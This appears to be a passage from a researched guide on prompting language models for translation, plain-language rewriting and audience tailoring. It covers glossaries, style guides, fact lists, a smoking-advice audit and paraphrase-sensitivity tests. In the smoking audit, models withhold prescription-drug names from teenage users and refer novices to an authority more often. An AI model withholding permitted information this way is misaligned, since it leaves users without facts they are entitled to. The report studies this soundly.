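The last system looked up approximate matches in the database, instructed the model to use them and rejected any output that contained fewer than half of them. Gebeşce and colleagues conclude that hard constraints disrupt fluency and that a model does better when it can reason about which terms fit. They base this on the last two rows, which they treat as results from the same model, but they also write that the last system used Mistral Large for this task. Another team's Mistral Large system scored about 50, so hard constraints probably did some harm, though less than the table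 suggests.

It is less clear that the reasoning helped, since Llama 4 Scout scored higher with a plain prompt. The last system had to use approximate matches, which lead to many unnecessary changes, so its low BLEU score may reflect those changes rather than lost fluency. The step-by-step system applied only exact or nearly exact matches, which may explain much of its lead.

Processing whole paragraphs seems the most practical option for a business because it needs no training. The team's prompt also told the model to use the same Turkish base form for an English term throughout the paragraph. But this method lowered Llama's score on the expert hints from 30% to 24%, so it doesn't make a model follow a term list more closely.

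These results suggest that a glossary prompt should say that its entries are base forms the model has to inflect, and should make a term compulsory only if the match is certain. They also suggest checking the output for the terms, because the model may not use them even when they are in the prompt.

### Turning a style guide into a system prompt

Style guides are harder to use than glossaries because every client writes them differently. In *Automated Information Extraction and Template Filling from Client Style Guides*, Graça, Cabarrão and Moniz (2026) tried to turn such guides into system prompts automatically. GPT-4o processed each guide in pieces, extracted the rules and sorted them under the headings of a fixed template. Most guides were about ten pages long, and the prompts had about 1,500 tokens.

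An editor then had to delete four unnecessary rules per guide on average and add 12 missing ones. The missing rules were often the ones where the client departs from normal usage, which are the main reason for having a style guide. The team found no invented rules, although GPT-4o sometimes misread an ambiguous one. Much of the text was lost from PDF files with columns and tables, so a plain text or Word file is a safer starting point.

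The template also needs some rules that seem too obvious to write down. When it listed only the client's exceptions, the translations followed those exceptions but neglected the ordinary grammar and punctuation of the target language. Adding a general instruction to follow that language's rules prevented this.

The team tested the prompts on descriptions of 28 products in seven languages, using two translation models from TransPerfect, the company where two of the three researchers work. One annotator per language compared how well the two models followed the guide. In 30.6% of the comparisons both did well, in 18.4% both did badly, and in the rest one was better. The better translation could still break the client's rules, so the share of acceptable texts is unknown. The team also made no translations without the guide, so we don't know how much it helped.

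Most of the errors were ones a client would notice at once. Both models translated trademarks and product names that should have stayed in English. They added local units next to the original ones instead of replacing them, and their German was sometimes formal when the guide asked for an informal tone. Software can protect a trademark or convert a unit more reliably than a prompt can.

Models that followed the guide well did not always translate well. The Danish annotator judged that both models followed the guide well for 22 of the 28 products, but gave the translations the lowest quality score of any language, 2.21 out of 5. One translation rendered "gingerbread man" as "pejsmand", roughly "fireplace man".

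### A pension letter in seven languages

Wrong terms can do more harm in a letter about money. In *A Two-Track Evaluation of LLM and NMT Translation for Regulated Pension Communication*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Radunovic (2026) examined Dutch letters and web pages for pension clients. Radunovic was concerned that a mistranslated instruction or an omitted condition can change what readers believe about their rights and duties. Radunovic didn't test readers' understanding but did find errors that could have this effect.

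Thirteen native speakers who worked in the Dutch pension sector rated translations of six texts. GPT-4, by then an old model, averaged 7.9 out of 10, while Azure Translator, a conventional system, averaged 5.9. The gap was largest for tone. Azure switched between formal and informal address within a single letter, for example between "Sie" and "du" in German.

GPT-4's errors were more isolated, and some involved important terms. It translated "arbeidsongeschikt", which means unable to work, as "disabled". Many disabled people have jobs, so a reader could conclude that the letter applies to everyone with a disability, or that it doesn't apply to someone who is off work with a long illness. GPT-4 also turned a partner pension into a "survivor's pension" and translated parts of web addresses.

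Radunovic recommends a short list of approved terms, a list of names that must stay in Dutch and one fixed form of address per language. The thesis didn't test these measures, but the results from WMT suggest that a term list would fix many errors like "disabled". A term list wouldn't restore a condition that the model had left out.

### When the required term is a hard word

In one of the Dutch letters, the fund tells clients that it will pay all or part of their pension contributions because they are unable to work and are receiving a state benefit. The fund calls this "premievrije deelname", literally "premium-free participation". Suppose the fund wants the letter in simple English and its glossary requires that literal translation. Here are some invented examples of what a model could write, with their Flesch-Kincaid grades.

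| Version | Grade |
|---|---|
| You no longer pay for your pension. | 2.3 |
| You have premium-free participation. | 18.4 |
| We pay all or part of your pension contribution. We call this premium-free participation. | 8.2 |

The first version is the easiest to read but also the most dangerous. A client for whom the fund pays only part would think they owe nothing, and nobody could look up the arrangement without its name. The second version follows the glossary but doesn't explain the arrangement. The third, like the Dutch letter, explains the arrangement before naming it.

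If a prompt asks for both simple words and the glossary term without ranking them, the model has to decide which matters more. It may drop the term, as Aya did when it wrote about "magical magnets". This prompt settles the conflict in advance:

> Translate this letter into English for adults who find official letters difficult. Use short sentences and everyday words. Use the glossary's translation of every listed term, even if a simpler word exists. When a term first appears, explain it in plain words and then name it. Keep every condition and every limit on an amount, such as "part of".

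Smartling's recommended starter prompt also ranks its instructions, putting approved terminology and earlier translations ahead of more natural wording. None of the experiments above compared a ranked prompt with an unranked one, so the fund should try both on a few letters. If it also sets a maximum school grade, it has to exempt the glossary terms, because the explanation alone scores 5.0 and naming the term adds more than three grades.

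The opposite ranking can be right for other texts. In a leaflet that explains pensions to schoolchildren, nobody has to look up "premium-free participation", so the prompt can require the explanation without the term.

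## Checking what the instruction removed or changed

Searching a text for glossary terms doesn't reveal whether a warning or a condition has disappeared. Suppose a pharmacy leaflet contains these invented instructions:

> Take one tablet twice a day for seven days, even if you feel better sooner. Do not take this medicine if you are allergic to penicillin. Most patients improve within three days. Call your doctor if you get a rash.

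Asked to rewrite them for a child aged ten, a model might produce this:

> This medicine sends tiny soldiers to fight the germs. Take it twice a day until you feel better. You will feel better in three days. Tell a grown-up if your skin itches.

The child's version omits the allergy warning, changes the seven days to "until you feel better", turns a likely improvement into a promise, and adds the soldiers. A readability formula doesn't detect any of this. The original sentence about the dose has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6.0 and the child's version has a grade of 2.3, so the change that could make a child stop treatment too early looks like an improvement. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers in two languages, uses the term "underinformative simplification" for fluent answers that omit or weaken key medical content.

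### Making a fact list

The most direct check is to list, before prompting the model, the claims the text must contain, one per row, with their numbers and conditions. Someone who knows the subject then marks each claim as kept, altered or missing. The table shows these marks for the child's version and for a second version written for a busy adult: "One tablet twice a day for seven days, even if you feel better. Not for people with a penicillin allergy. Call your doctor about any rash."

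| Required fact | Busy adult | Child aged ten |
|---|---|---|
| One tablet twice a day | Kept | Altered: no number of tablets |
| Seven days, even if you feel better | Kept | Altered: "until you feel better" |
| Not with a penicillin allergy | Kept | Missing |
| Most patients improve within three days | Missing | Altered: now a promise |
| Call a doctor about a rash | Kept | Altered: tell a grown-up about itching |
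| Additions | None | Soldiers that fight germs |

Some of the changes are acceptable. The adult doesn't need to be told the usual recovery time, and a child should tell a grown-up. But a rash doesn't always itch, so that row still needs a correction.

A version written without any audience instruction is useful for comparison. If a fact is missing there too, the instruction probably isn't the cause. Outputs vary by chance, so the comparison needs several for each reader.

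The row for additions matters because checking a text against a list of required facts won't catch invented ones. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, reviewers compared 70 consent texts written by a model with 70 written by physicians. They found invented content in 19 of the model's texts and none of the physicians'. The physicians left something out more often, in 14 texts compared with the model's 6, though that difference could be due to chance.

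A model can do a first round of checking. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) describe one such check at Google in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*. A Gemini model splits the original into single claims, matches each to a passage in the rewrite, lists anything in the rewrite that has no match, and then adds up the weighted errors.

| Error | Weight |
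|---|---|
| False addition, or a claim that has become false | 4 |
| Serious distortion | 3 |
| Whole claim missing, or nuance lost | 2 |
| Detail lost, minor distortion or off-topic addition | 1 |

The team set these weights by judgement. Each missing claim takes two points off the score, whatever it is about, so omitting the penicillin warning would count no more than omitting the recovery time. The publisher of a leaflet should therefore also mark the facts whose omission could harm a reader.

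Some evidence suggests that models can do this marking well. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, five models and three human experts checked facts in summaries of prostate cancer research. The two panels agreed better with each other (kappa 0.67) than the experts did among themselves (0.43). However, the test covered summaries of only ten papers. A subject expert also still has to decide what to do about an altered claim. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) recommends that outside readers mark the passages they find hard and that experts check terminology and the strength of the claims.

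### Missing warnings, broader claims and new explanations

A text can score high for accuracy and still leave out important advice. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients’ Questions*, specialists rated seventh-grade-level leaflets on rare eye diseases between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy. The omission they noted most often was long-term surveillance, the repeated check-ups that such patients need. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) gives a legal example, an insurance clause whose simplified version leaves out the maximum amount covered.

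Altered claims are harder to spot than missing ones. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries turned findings about the people studied into general rules, changed the past tense to the present, or turned results into advice. In a direct comparison, the odds of such broad claims were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries by human experts.

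Asking for accuracy raised the odds of a broad claim by about 90% compared with a plain request for a summary. When ChatGPT-4o summarised 100 medical abstracts, 65 summaries contained a broad claim after the plain request and 80 after the request for accuracy. Of the abstracts themselves, 20 contained one. The measure is strict, since it counts statements like "the drug lowers blood pressure", which is often a fair way to report a trial in plain language. The models are also old, the three Claude models didn't differ significantly from the abstracts, and none of the prompts named a reader. Still, the result is a good reason to list the qualifications a text must keep instead of just adding "be accurate" to the prompt.

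Explaining something to a beginner usually requires material that the source doesn't contain, such as a definition or a comparison. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had five models summarise health research with and without a profile of the reader. For each added explanation, they checked whether any of five passages retrieved from the medical literature supported it. The profile lowered the share of supported explanations in all five models, by 8 to 16 percentage points. With GPT-5.2, that share fell from 64.2% to 50.9%, while the share of the reader's questions that the summary covered rose from 42.5% to 56.4%. Explanations that the five passages didn't support may still be true, but the results suggest that editors have more to check when a text is tailored to its reader.

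Describing the reader can remove content even when the description has no bearing on what the reader knows. In one case from *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026), a user asked about the Higgs boson, a particle in physics. When the prompt described the user as blind and using a screen reader, one model dropped nearly all the mathematics and wrote about an "invisible medium" instead. Screen readers can handle properly formatted equations, so this didn't help the user. This is a single case, but the averages for the whole test also show that a readability formula is a poor way to detect such losses. The answers lost much of their rigour, while their Flesch-Kincaid grade fell by less than one grade.

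### Twelve people ask how to quit smoking

The largest comparison of this kind concerns advice on quitting smoking. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, October 2026) used twelve invented people, with a novice, an informed person and an expert at each of the ages 16, 21, 40 and 68. Each introduced themselves in a line or two, for example as a 40-year-old lung specialist who smokes in secret. They asked how to quit, how to quit with gummies, how to quit with a necklace and how to quit while pregnant.

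The team put every question to six models five times, with and without a special system prompt, which gave 2,880 responses. Software then searched each response for seven categories of fact:

- nicotine replacement, such as patches and gum
- prescription drugs
- behavioural therapy
- withdrawal symptoms
- health risks
- telephone quitlines
- stopping abruptly ("cold turkey")

The system prompt set what the team calls a factual floor, the minimum facts every user should receive when relevant. It required the first five categories, including the names of the two main prescription drugs, varenicline and bupropion. It prohibited omitting drug names on the grounds that a user seemed young, or sending users to an authority figure instead of answering. It allowed tone, vocabulary and examples to vary. For pregnant users, it prohibited recommending nicotine replacement or prescription drugs.

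The table shows the percentage of responses that named a prescription drug.

| Model | Age 16, no floor | Age 40, no floor | Age 16, floor | Age 40, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 | 78 | 100 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 97 | 97 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 90 | 93 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 65 | 87 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 88 | 83 | 83 |
| Grok 4.3 | 55 | 98 | 75 | 75 |

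Without the floor, every model named these drugs least often to teenagers, at a rate 32 to 67 percentage points below that of the age group with the highest rate. With the floor, the gap between the highest and lowest rates shrank to between 2 and 10 points. The total number of facts varied much less with age, differing by only 0.17 to 0.68 out of seven, so counting facts alone would have mostly missed the omitted drug names.

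Grok's rate for 40-year-olds appears worse because of the pregnancy question, which makes up a quarter of the responses. All twelve people asked it, including the 68-year-olds. With the floor, Grok named the drugs in only 12% of its answers to that question, as the exception encouraged. The published rates imply that it named them in all 180 of its other answers.

### Experts received fewer facts

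Five of the six models included fewer of the seven facts when writing for experts than when writing for beginners.

| Model | Experts compared with novices, no floor | All readers, no floor | All readers, floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.99 | 4.10 | 4.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.43 | 3.71 | 5.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.53 | 5.01 | 5.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.34 | 4.41 | 5.77 |
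| GPT-5.5 | +0.20 | 4.86 | 6.05 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.52 | 6.14 | 5.53 |

The last two columns leave out the pregnancy question. In one example, Claude Sonnet's answer to the lung specialist dwelt on the shame that health workers feel about smoking and contained two of the seven facts. Its answer to a 16-year-old novice contained three and advised talking to a trusted adult. With the floor, the two answers contained five and six facts, respectively.

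Yousefi and colleagues suggest that the models may treat a claim of expertise as a sign that the user already knows the basics. A specialist who has never tried to quit may need the same reminder as anyone else, though leaving it out could be reasonable in a conversation between colleagues. People who describe themselves to get a better answer could get a less complete one. Novices had a different disadvantage, because all six models referred them to a doctor or other authority more often than they referred experts. Claude Haiku did so in 61% of its answers to novices and 9% of those to experts.

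The floor narrowed the gap between experts and novices in three of the five affected models. It increased the total number of facts in five models, though the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be due to chance. In Grok the total fell by 0.61. Most of that loss is harmless because it came from mentions of quitting cold turkey, which dropped from 56% to 4% after the prompt ruled out methods without good evidence. But mentions of health risks also fell, from 83% to 63%, although the prompt required them. Grok's answers had become less than half as long, and the shortening apparently removed some required content.

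The audit doesn't isolate the effect of age or expertise, because the teenagers had only recently started smoking, the retired people had smoked for decades, and the experts had different jobs. The scoring also favours the floor, since five of the seven categories were in the prompt. The software only matched words, so "take varenicline" and "do not take varenicline" counted equally. When the team read a sample of the pregnancy answers written with the floor, none recommended a prescription drug, although most models still named the drugs to warn against them. A fact list therefore has to record the advice about each drug as well as its name.

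### When leaving something out is right

Prescription drugs for quitting smoking aren't approved in the United States for people under 18, so part of the difference between answers for teenagers and adults is medically justified. But the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national guidance, did not find these treatments harmful to adolescents; it found too little evidence to judge them. Yousefi and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial in which varenicline, added to counselling, helped people aged 16 to 25 stop vaping. They argue that a model can name a drug and explain why it isn't a first choice for teenagers without recommending it to them.

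That distinction works for other subjects too. An omission is usually fine if what remains is true and the reader wouldn't act differently with the missing fact. A ten-year-old reading about heart attacks doesn't need to know about biomarkers, but does need to be told to call for help at once. An omission is a defect if it leaves a false belief behind, as with the magical magnets that the science teacher rejected, or if it hides a choice or danger that concerns the reader. With a young child, the fact may belong in a note to the parent, but that may not work for a 16-year-old who smokes, who may be asking a chatbot because no parent knows.

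A floor can take age into account. The one in the audit treated all ages alike, and Yousefi and colleagues recommend one that doesn't. For the smoking example, it might read:

> Include every fact on the list for every reader. You may change the wording, tone and examples. If the reader is under 18, do not recommend prescription drugs for quitting. Say that they exist, that there is too little evidence to recommend them routinely at this age, and that a doctor can discuss them.

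Nobody has tested this wording. The results for Grok show that it would need testing on each model, counting every required fact, not only the one that prompted the rule.

### What readers understood and how sure they felt

Even if every fact is present, readers may not understand the text. Guidroz and colleagues tested this in a May 2025 study with 4,563 adults and 31 difficult texts from medicine, biology, law, finance, literature and technology. An older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, simplified the texts, using a prompt that had gone through 824 rounds of automatic revision to make the results easier to read without losing information. Participants, none of whom had a background in the subject, saw the original, the simplified version or both. They then answered two five-option multiple-choice questions per text, and only some could look back at the text while answering.

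Among people who could look back at the text, those given the original answered 44.3% of the questions correctly and those given the simplified version answered 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was about the same for people who couldn't look back. Medical research papers showed the largest gain, at 14.6 points, compared with between 3.5 and 5.5 points for finance, technology and law. The simplified medical texts explained terms such as "fibrosis" where they occurred, which probably helped.

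Participants also rated their confidence in each answer and how easy the questions were, on five-point scales. Simplification raised confidence by 0.24 points and perceived ease by 0.33, which are 6% and 8% of the scale's range. Correct answers rose by 3.9%, but comparing these figures is rough because the units differ.

The results for individual subjects are better evidence. If the groups were about equal in size, the overall average implies that correct answers fell by about two points in biology and literature combined. That fall may be due to chance, but confidence rose significantly in both subjects.

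So a simpler text can make people more confident without making them right more often. This is risky with a medicine leaflet, because someone who wrongly believes they understand the dose has no reason to ask a pharmacist. The study reports only average confidence, so we can't tell how many people became more confident in wrong answers. Some may have been too unsure before. Even with the simplified texts, more than half of the answers were wrong, although paid survey participants may have hurried.

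Readers' ratings of a text are also an uncertain guide to how well they understood it. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* by Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), 150 people read model-written and human-written summaries of medical research. They rated the two kinds about equally, and readability formulas scored the models' summaries as easier, but people answered more questions correctly after reading the human-written ones. Higher ratings went with slightly better understanding in that study, but Chan and colleagues found no such link among their 50 readers. A publisher learns more by asking a few intended readers "How many days do you take it?" than by asking whether the leaflet was clear.

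### Easier to read, but how accurate?

Three studies of medical texts show how hard it is to measure what a text loses when it is made more readable. In *Making Knowledge Accessible*, Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025) had two mid-sized open models rewrite biomedical abstracts for people with a basic high-school education, and compared the results with rewrites by human experts.

| | Human experts | Mistral Small 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
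|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 12.7 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Dale-Chall grade | 9.4 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Length compared with the original | 109% | 83% | 85% |
| BERTScore | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The models wrote more simply than the experts according to the Flesch-Kincaid formula, but less simply according to Dale-Chall, which uses a list of familiar words. The experts made the texts longer, often because they explained terms, while the models made them shorter.

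BERTScore uses a language model to compare the words of two texts by meaning. Githinji and colleagues conclude from its scores that Mistral preserved the content as well as the experts did. The scores don't justify this conclusion, because a rewrite that copies most sentences but drops one warning can score very well, and an explanation added by an expert can lower the score.

The prompt itself also encouraged the models to leave out information. It prohibited summarising but allowed them to delete sentences meant for scientists, and it required them to remove confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a result is. If nothing replaces the intervals, uncertain findings look more certain than they are. A better prompt would ask the models to express the uncertainty in words, such as "the real effect may be much smaller".

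Strong models can lower the reading level without adding many errors. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (2026), Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues had models answer 400 questions about eye problems, matching the difficulty of each answer to that of the question. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 stayed above 98% accuracy with every prompt, while a small open model's accuracy fell from 90% to as low as 83.75%. But an answer that left something out still counted as accurate. A separate completeness score fell slightly, from 2.91 to 2.80 out of 3, for both strong models with the most effective prompt. That score recorded only whether the answer addressed each question the patient had asked, so leaving out a warning the patient hadn't asked about wouldn't have lowered it.

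*Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes MediClear, a system that finds passages in trusted diabetes sources and has GPT-4o-mini, an old small model, answer from them at sixth-grade level or below. On 30 common questions, the average reading grade fell from 7.1 to 4.3, and 29 answers met the target. On ten harder questions, it fell from 11.8 to 5.0. The study didn't test accuracy.

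Ten people gave the answers 49 ratings, averaging 4.76 out of 5 for ease and 4.02 for trustworthiness. Five of the ten had a medical background, but the reported averages imply that they gave at most a couple of the ratings. The high trust score therefore comes almost entirely from people who couldn't easily have spotted a medical error.

MediClear's prompt also lists about 30 word replacements, some of which change the meaning. Replacing "prevent" with "stop" could turn "exercise can help prevent type 2 diabetes" into "exercise can help stop type 2 diabetes", which a patient who already has the disease might read as a promise of a cure. The list also replaces "glycated haemoglobin" with "blood sugar test". Glycated haemoglobin reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months, whereas the finger-prick test that many patients do at home measures it at one moment. A patient told to have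 a "blood sugar test" every few months might think the home test is enough. "A lab test of your average blood sugar over three months" is longer, but it distinguishes the two tests.

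## Testing whether rewording the prompt changes the result

A paraphrase test runs the same inputs several times under each of several equivalent prompts, to separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. Suppose a hospital changes its prompt from "Write for a child aged eight" to "Your reader is an eight-year-old", and the next leaflet has longer sentences and no allergy warning. The new wording may have caused the changes, but the old prompt might also have produced such a leaflet one time in ten.

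### How to run a paraphrase test

1. Fix everything except the wording, including the source texts, the model version, the temperature and the system prompt.
2. Write about five prompts that make the same request. Each has to state the same reader, limits and required facts.
3. Run every prompt about ten times on every source text. Mix the order, so that an update to the model during the test can't affect only one prompt.
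4. Score all outputs the same way, for example by words per sentence and by required facts, without knowing which prompt produced them.
5. Compare the gaps between prompts with the gaps between runs of the same prompt.

The last step needs some arithmetic. Say ten outputs from the first prompt average 9.0 words per sentence and ten from the second average 10.5. Within each prompt, the standard deviation, which measures how far single outputs typically lie from their average, is 2 words. If the wording made no difference, the gap between the two averages would typically be about this large:

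√(2²/10 + 2²/10) ≈ 0.89 words

The observed gap of 1.5 words is 1.7 times the typical gap expected by chance, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. With 40 outputs per prompt, the typical chance gap would shrink to 0.45 words, and chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap of 1.5 words.

A shuffling test gives a similar answer without the formula. It pools the 20 scores, splits them at random into two groups of ten, records the gap between the groups, and repeats this a few thousand times. If fewer than one shuffle in 20 produces a gap as large as the real one, the wording probably matters. With several source texts, shuffling the scores separately for each text keeps differences between texts from hiding the effect of the wording. Five prompts make ten pairs, and with that many comparisons one pair will often look different by chance.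 Comparing the largest real gap with the largest gap in each shuffle corrects for this.

Rewording a prompt can make a real difference that is still too small to matter. One way to judge its size is to compare it with the effect of asking for a different reader, such as a twelve-year-old. If rewording a request for an eight-year-old reader changes the sentences as much as switching to a twelve-year-old does, prompt sensitivity is as strong as the effect the writer wanted.

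### Stable lists that changed with the prompt

Repeating a single prompt doesn't show whether rewording it would change the result. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models data on 127 genes whose activity might differ between two kinds of tissue. The prompt asked for the 20 genes most likely to show a real difference. Riasat ran two similar versions of the prompt ten times each at temperature zero, and each version gave highly stable lists across runs. The table compares the lists from the two versions. The Jaccard index is the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

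| Model | Jaccard index | Genes in both lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 of 20 |

Gemini's two lists of 20 genes had no more in common than two random picks from the same 127, which would share about three. Repeated runs of either prompt would not have revealed this, because ten identical answers at temperature zero provide little more information than one.

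However, the two prompts weren't equivalent. One told the model to weigh both the size of the difference and the statistical evidence for it, while the other told it to rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. A model that follows instructions should return different lists, so Gemini's change may have been correct. Claude's perfect match isn't reassuring, because a model can also return the same list when it makes little use of the prompt, and on another ranking prompt Claude returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the data.

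The experiment therefore supports checking that rewordings are equivalent more than it supports the claim that models are fragile. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check this. The researchers started with 285 questions about what to deal with first, such as a dog in a raincoat or an unprotected watercolour in the rain. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each question once, with instructions to keep every fact, every number and the order of the options. Two other models then separately judged whether the rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, read as natural English and actually changed the wording. The researchers dropped any rewrite that either judge faulted on any point, which left 262, and read 50 of those themselves. They did not use the tested models' answers to select rewrites. This matters because choosing wordings after seeing the results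 can make a model look more or less stable than it is.

Rewording an audience instruction slightly can easily change what it asks for. "Explain it to an eight-year-old" and "Explain it like an eight-year-old" differ by one word, but the second can mean that the text should sound as if a child wrote it.

### Separating hard texts from sensitive ones

When some outputs meet their target and others don't, the cause may be the source text or the prompt. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate the two by splitting the variance, which is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. Let Y be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, D the item (a question or source text) and P the prompt:

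Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term is the variance of the items' hit rates, so it is large if some items are much harder than others. The second is the average variance within an item, which comes from items that are hits under some prompts and misses under others. The variance within an item with hit rate p is p × (1 − p). Brittleness is the second term divided by the sum of the two terms.

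Suppose a school wants four passages rewritten for eight-year-olds. It tries five wordings of the prompt, once each, and counts a result as a success if it is at the right reading level.

| Passage | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Volcanoes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Magnets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
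| Vaccines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 20 results are hits, so the mean is 0.5 and every result is 0.5 away from it.

- Total variance: 0.5² = 0.25
- Item difficulty: (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.5²) ÷ 4 = 0.17
- Prompt: (0 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.08
- Brittleness: 0.08 ÷ 0.25 = 32%

Every wording has two hits out of four, but the results for volcanoes and magnets changed with the wording. Comparing only the averages would miss these changes.

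The 32% may still be too high, because the school ran each wording only once. It could check by running each wording ten times on the volcano passage. If the first four wordings always produce a hit and the fifth never does, all of the passage's variance of 0.16 comes from the wording. If all five wordings produce a hit eight times out of ten, all of it comes from chance. With only one run per wording, the school can't tell these cases apart. Romanou and colleagues also used single runs, so they treat their prompt term as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

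By this measure, the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models they tested and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. A high share doesn't always mean a worse model, though. If a better model had hit rates of 1, 1, 1 and 0.8 on the four passages, its prompt variance would be 0.04, half as much as before, but its brittleness would be 84% because the passages would hardly differ in difficulty. Romanou and colleagues give a similar explanation for the high brittleness they found on MMLU and GPQA, two sets of exam questions that many models now answer about equally well. A report on a paraphrase test should therefore give the amount of prompt variance as well as its share of the total.

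### Large swings and rigid scoring

Concern about prompt wording dates mainly from 2023, when Sclar, Choi and colleagues published *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and separators. On some tasks, this changed the accuracy of the model Llama 2 13B by up to 76 percentage points.

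In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the reported sensitivity to how researchers score answers. In many multiple-choice tests, software calculates which option the model is most likely to produce next and counts that as its choice, without having the model write an answer. If a prompt makes the model likely to start with "The correct answer is", the probabilities of the bare letters A to D may reflect its knowledge poorly. In tests with written answers, software often counts matching words, which penalises synonyms, as BLEU does.

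One study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. It scored the answers once with rigid methods and once with an LLM judge that received the question, the correct answer and the model's response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.005. It also raised the average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of maths problems, the rigid method was about as consistent as the judge because its software recognised equivalent expressions.

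Human annotators then checked the answers to 50 questions from each of six collections. For 73% of the questions, their verdict was the same for all 12 templates, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. But for the other 27%, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this happened with nearly half. Even Gemma 2, whose average on ARC-Challenge barely moved, had mixed results on 7 of the 50 questions from that collection. The model's gains and losses cancelled out, as in the school's table. A stable average is fine for comparing two models on thousands of questions, but it is less useful to a hospital that needs one particular leaflet to be right.

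Romanou and colleagues changed the questions rather than the instructions around them, and had the models write out their answers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over six collections of multiple-choice questions. Newer models have since replaced the two commercial models they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

| Model | Typos | Small words deleted | Spaces inserted | Quotation marks added | Worst of three paraphrases |
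|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −4.3 | −4.6 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 | −9.3 | −8.3 | −4.5 | −0.8 | −5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | −7.5 | −5.1 | −1.5 | −4.6 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −7.5 | −7.0 | −5.5 | −6.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9.3 | −6.2 | −9.4 | −21.6 | +1.8 |

Typos lowered GPT-5's score the most, and inserted spaces lowered Claude's the most. Both changes were severe. Each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, and each character had a 10% chance of being followed by up to ten extra spaces. Few companies would use a prompt with so many errors, although their customers might type one. Sensible paraphrases lowered most models' scores by less than one point, perhaps partly because GPT-4o wrote them and may have tidied up the questions.

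GPT-5 is the exception, losing 4.6 to 5.7 points with each of the three paraphrases. The team ran it with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive to changes in the prompt. It also lost 3.7 points when the team only added spaces around punctuation marks, so the loss may have little to do with paraphrasing itself. The team counted only the letter inside a required tag, so some of the losses in the table may be formatting errors of the kind Hua and colleagues warn about.

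The two sets of results are compatible. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions around clean questions, while most of the losses in *Brittlebench* came from damaged questions. In both studies, reasonable rewording had little effect on the average accuracy of most models.

### Errors in a translation prompt

Errors in the prompt can also carry over into the output. When Romanou and colleagues split words in a programming task, the models copied the broken words into their code, which then failed to run, though the logic was often still correct. Having models write out their reasoning helped only a little. In multiple-choice tests with the three most damaging kinds of error, it reduced Claude's average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

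*How Important is "Perfect" English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for translation. Character-level errors did more harm than changes of phrasing, and a good prompt with many errors could do worse than a minimal prompt with none. The errors mainly made the models worse at following instructions and had less direct effect on translation quality. If a translation doesn't follow a company's formal-address rule, the company should therefore proofread its prompt before concluding that the model can't write formal German.

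### Why open-ended text varies more

A model can reach the same multiple-choice answer through many different chains of words, but when it writes a leaflet, the words themselves are the result. Suppose rewording the prompt gives each token a 2% chance of changing. A one-token answer then stays the same 98% of the time, but a 100-token text stays the same only 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). The real effect is stronger, since each changed token also affects the ones after it. Most of these changes are harmless, but they affect scores for sentence length or tone, even when they wouldn't affect a score for choosing the correct letter.

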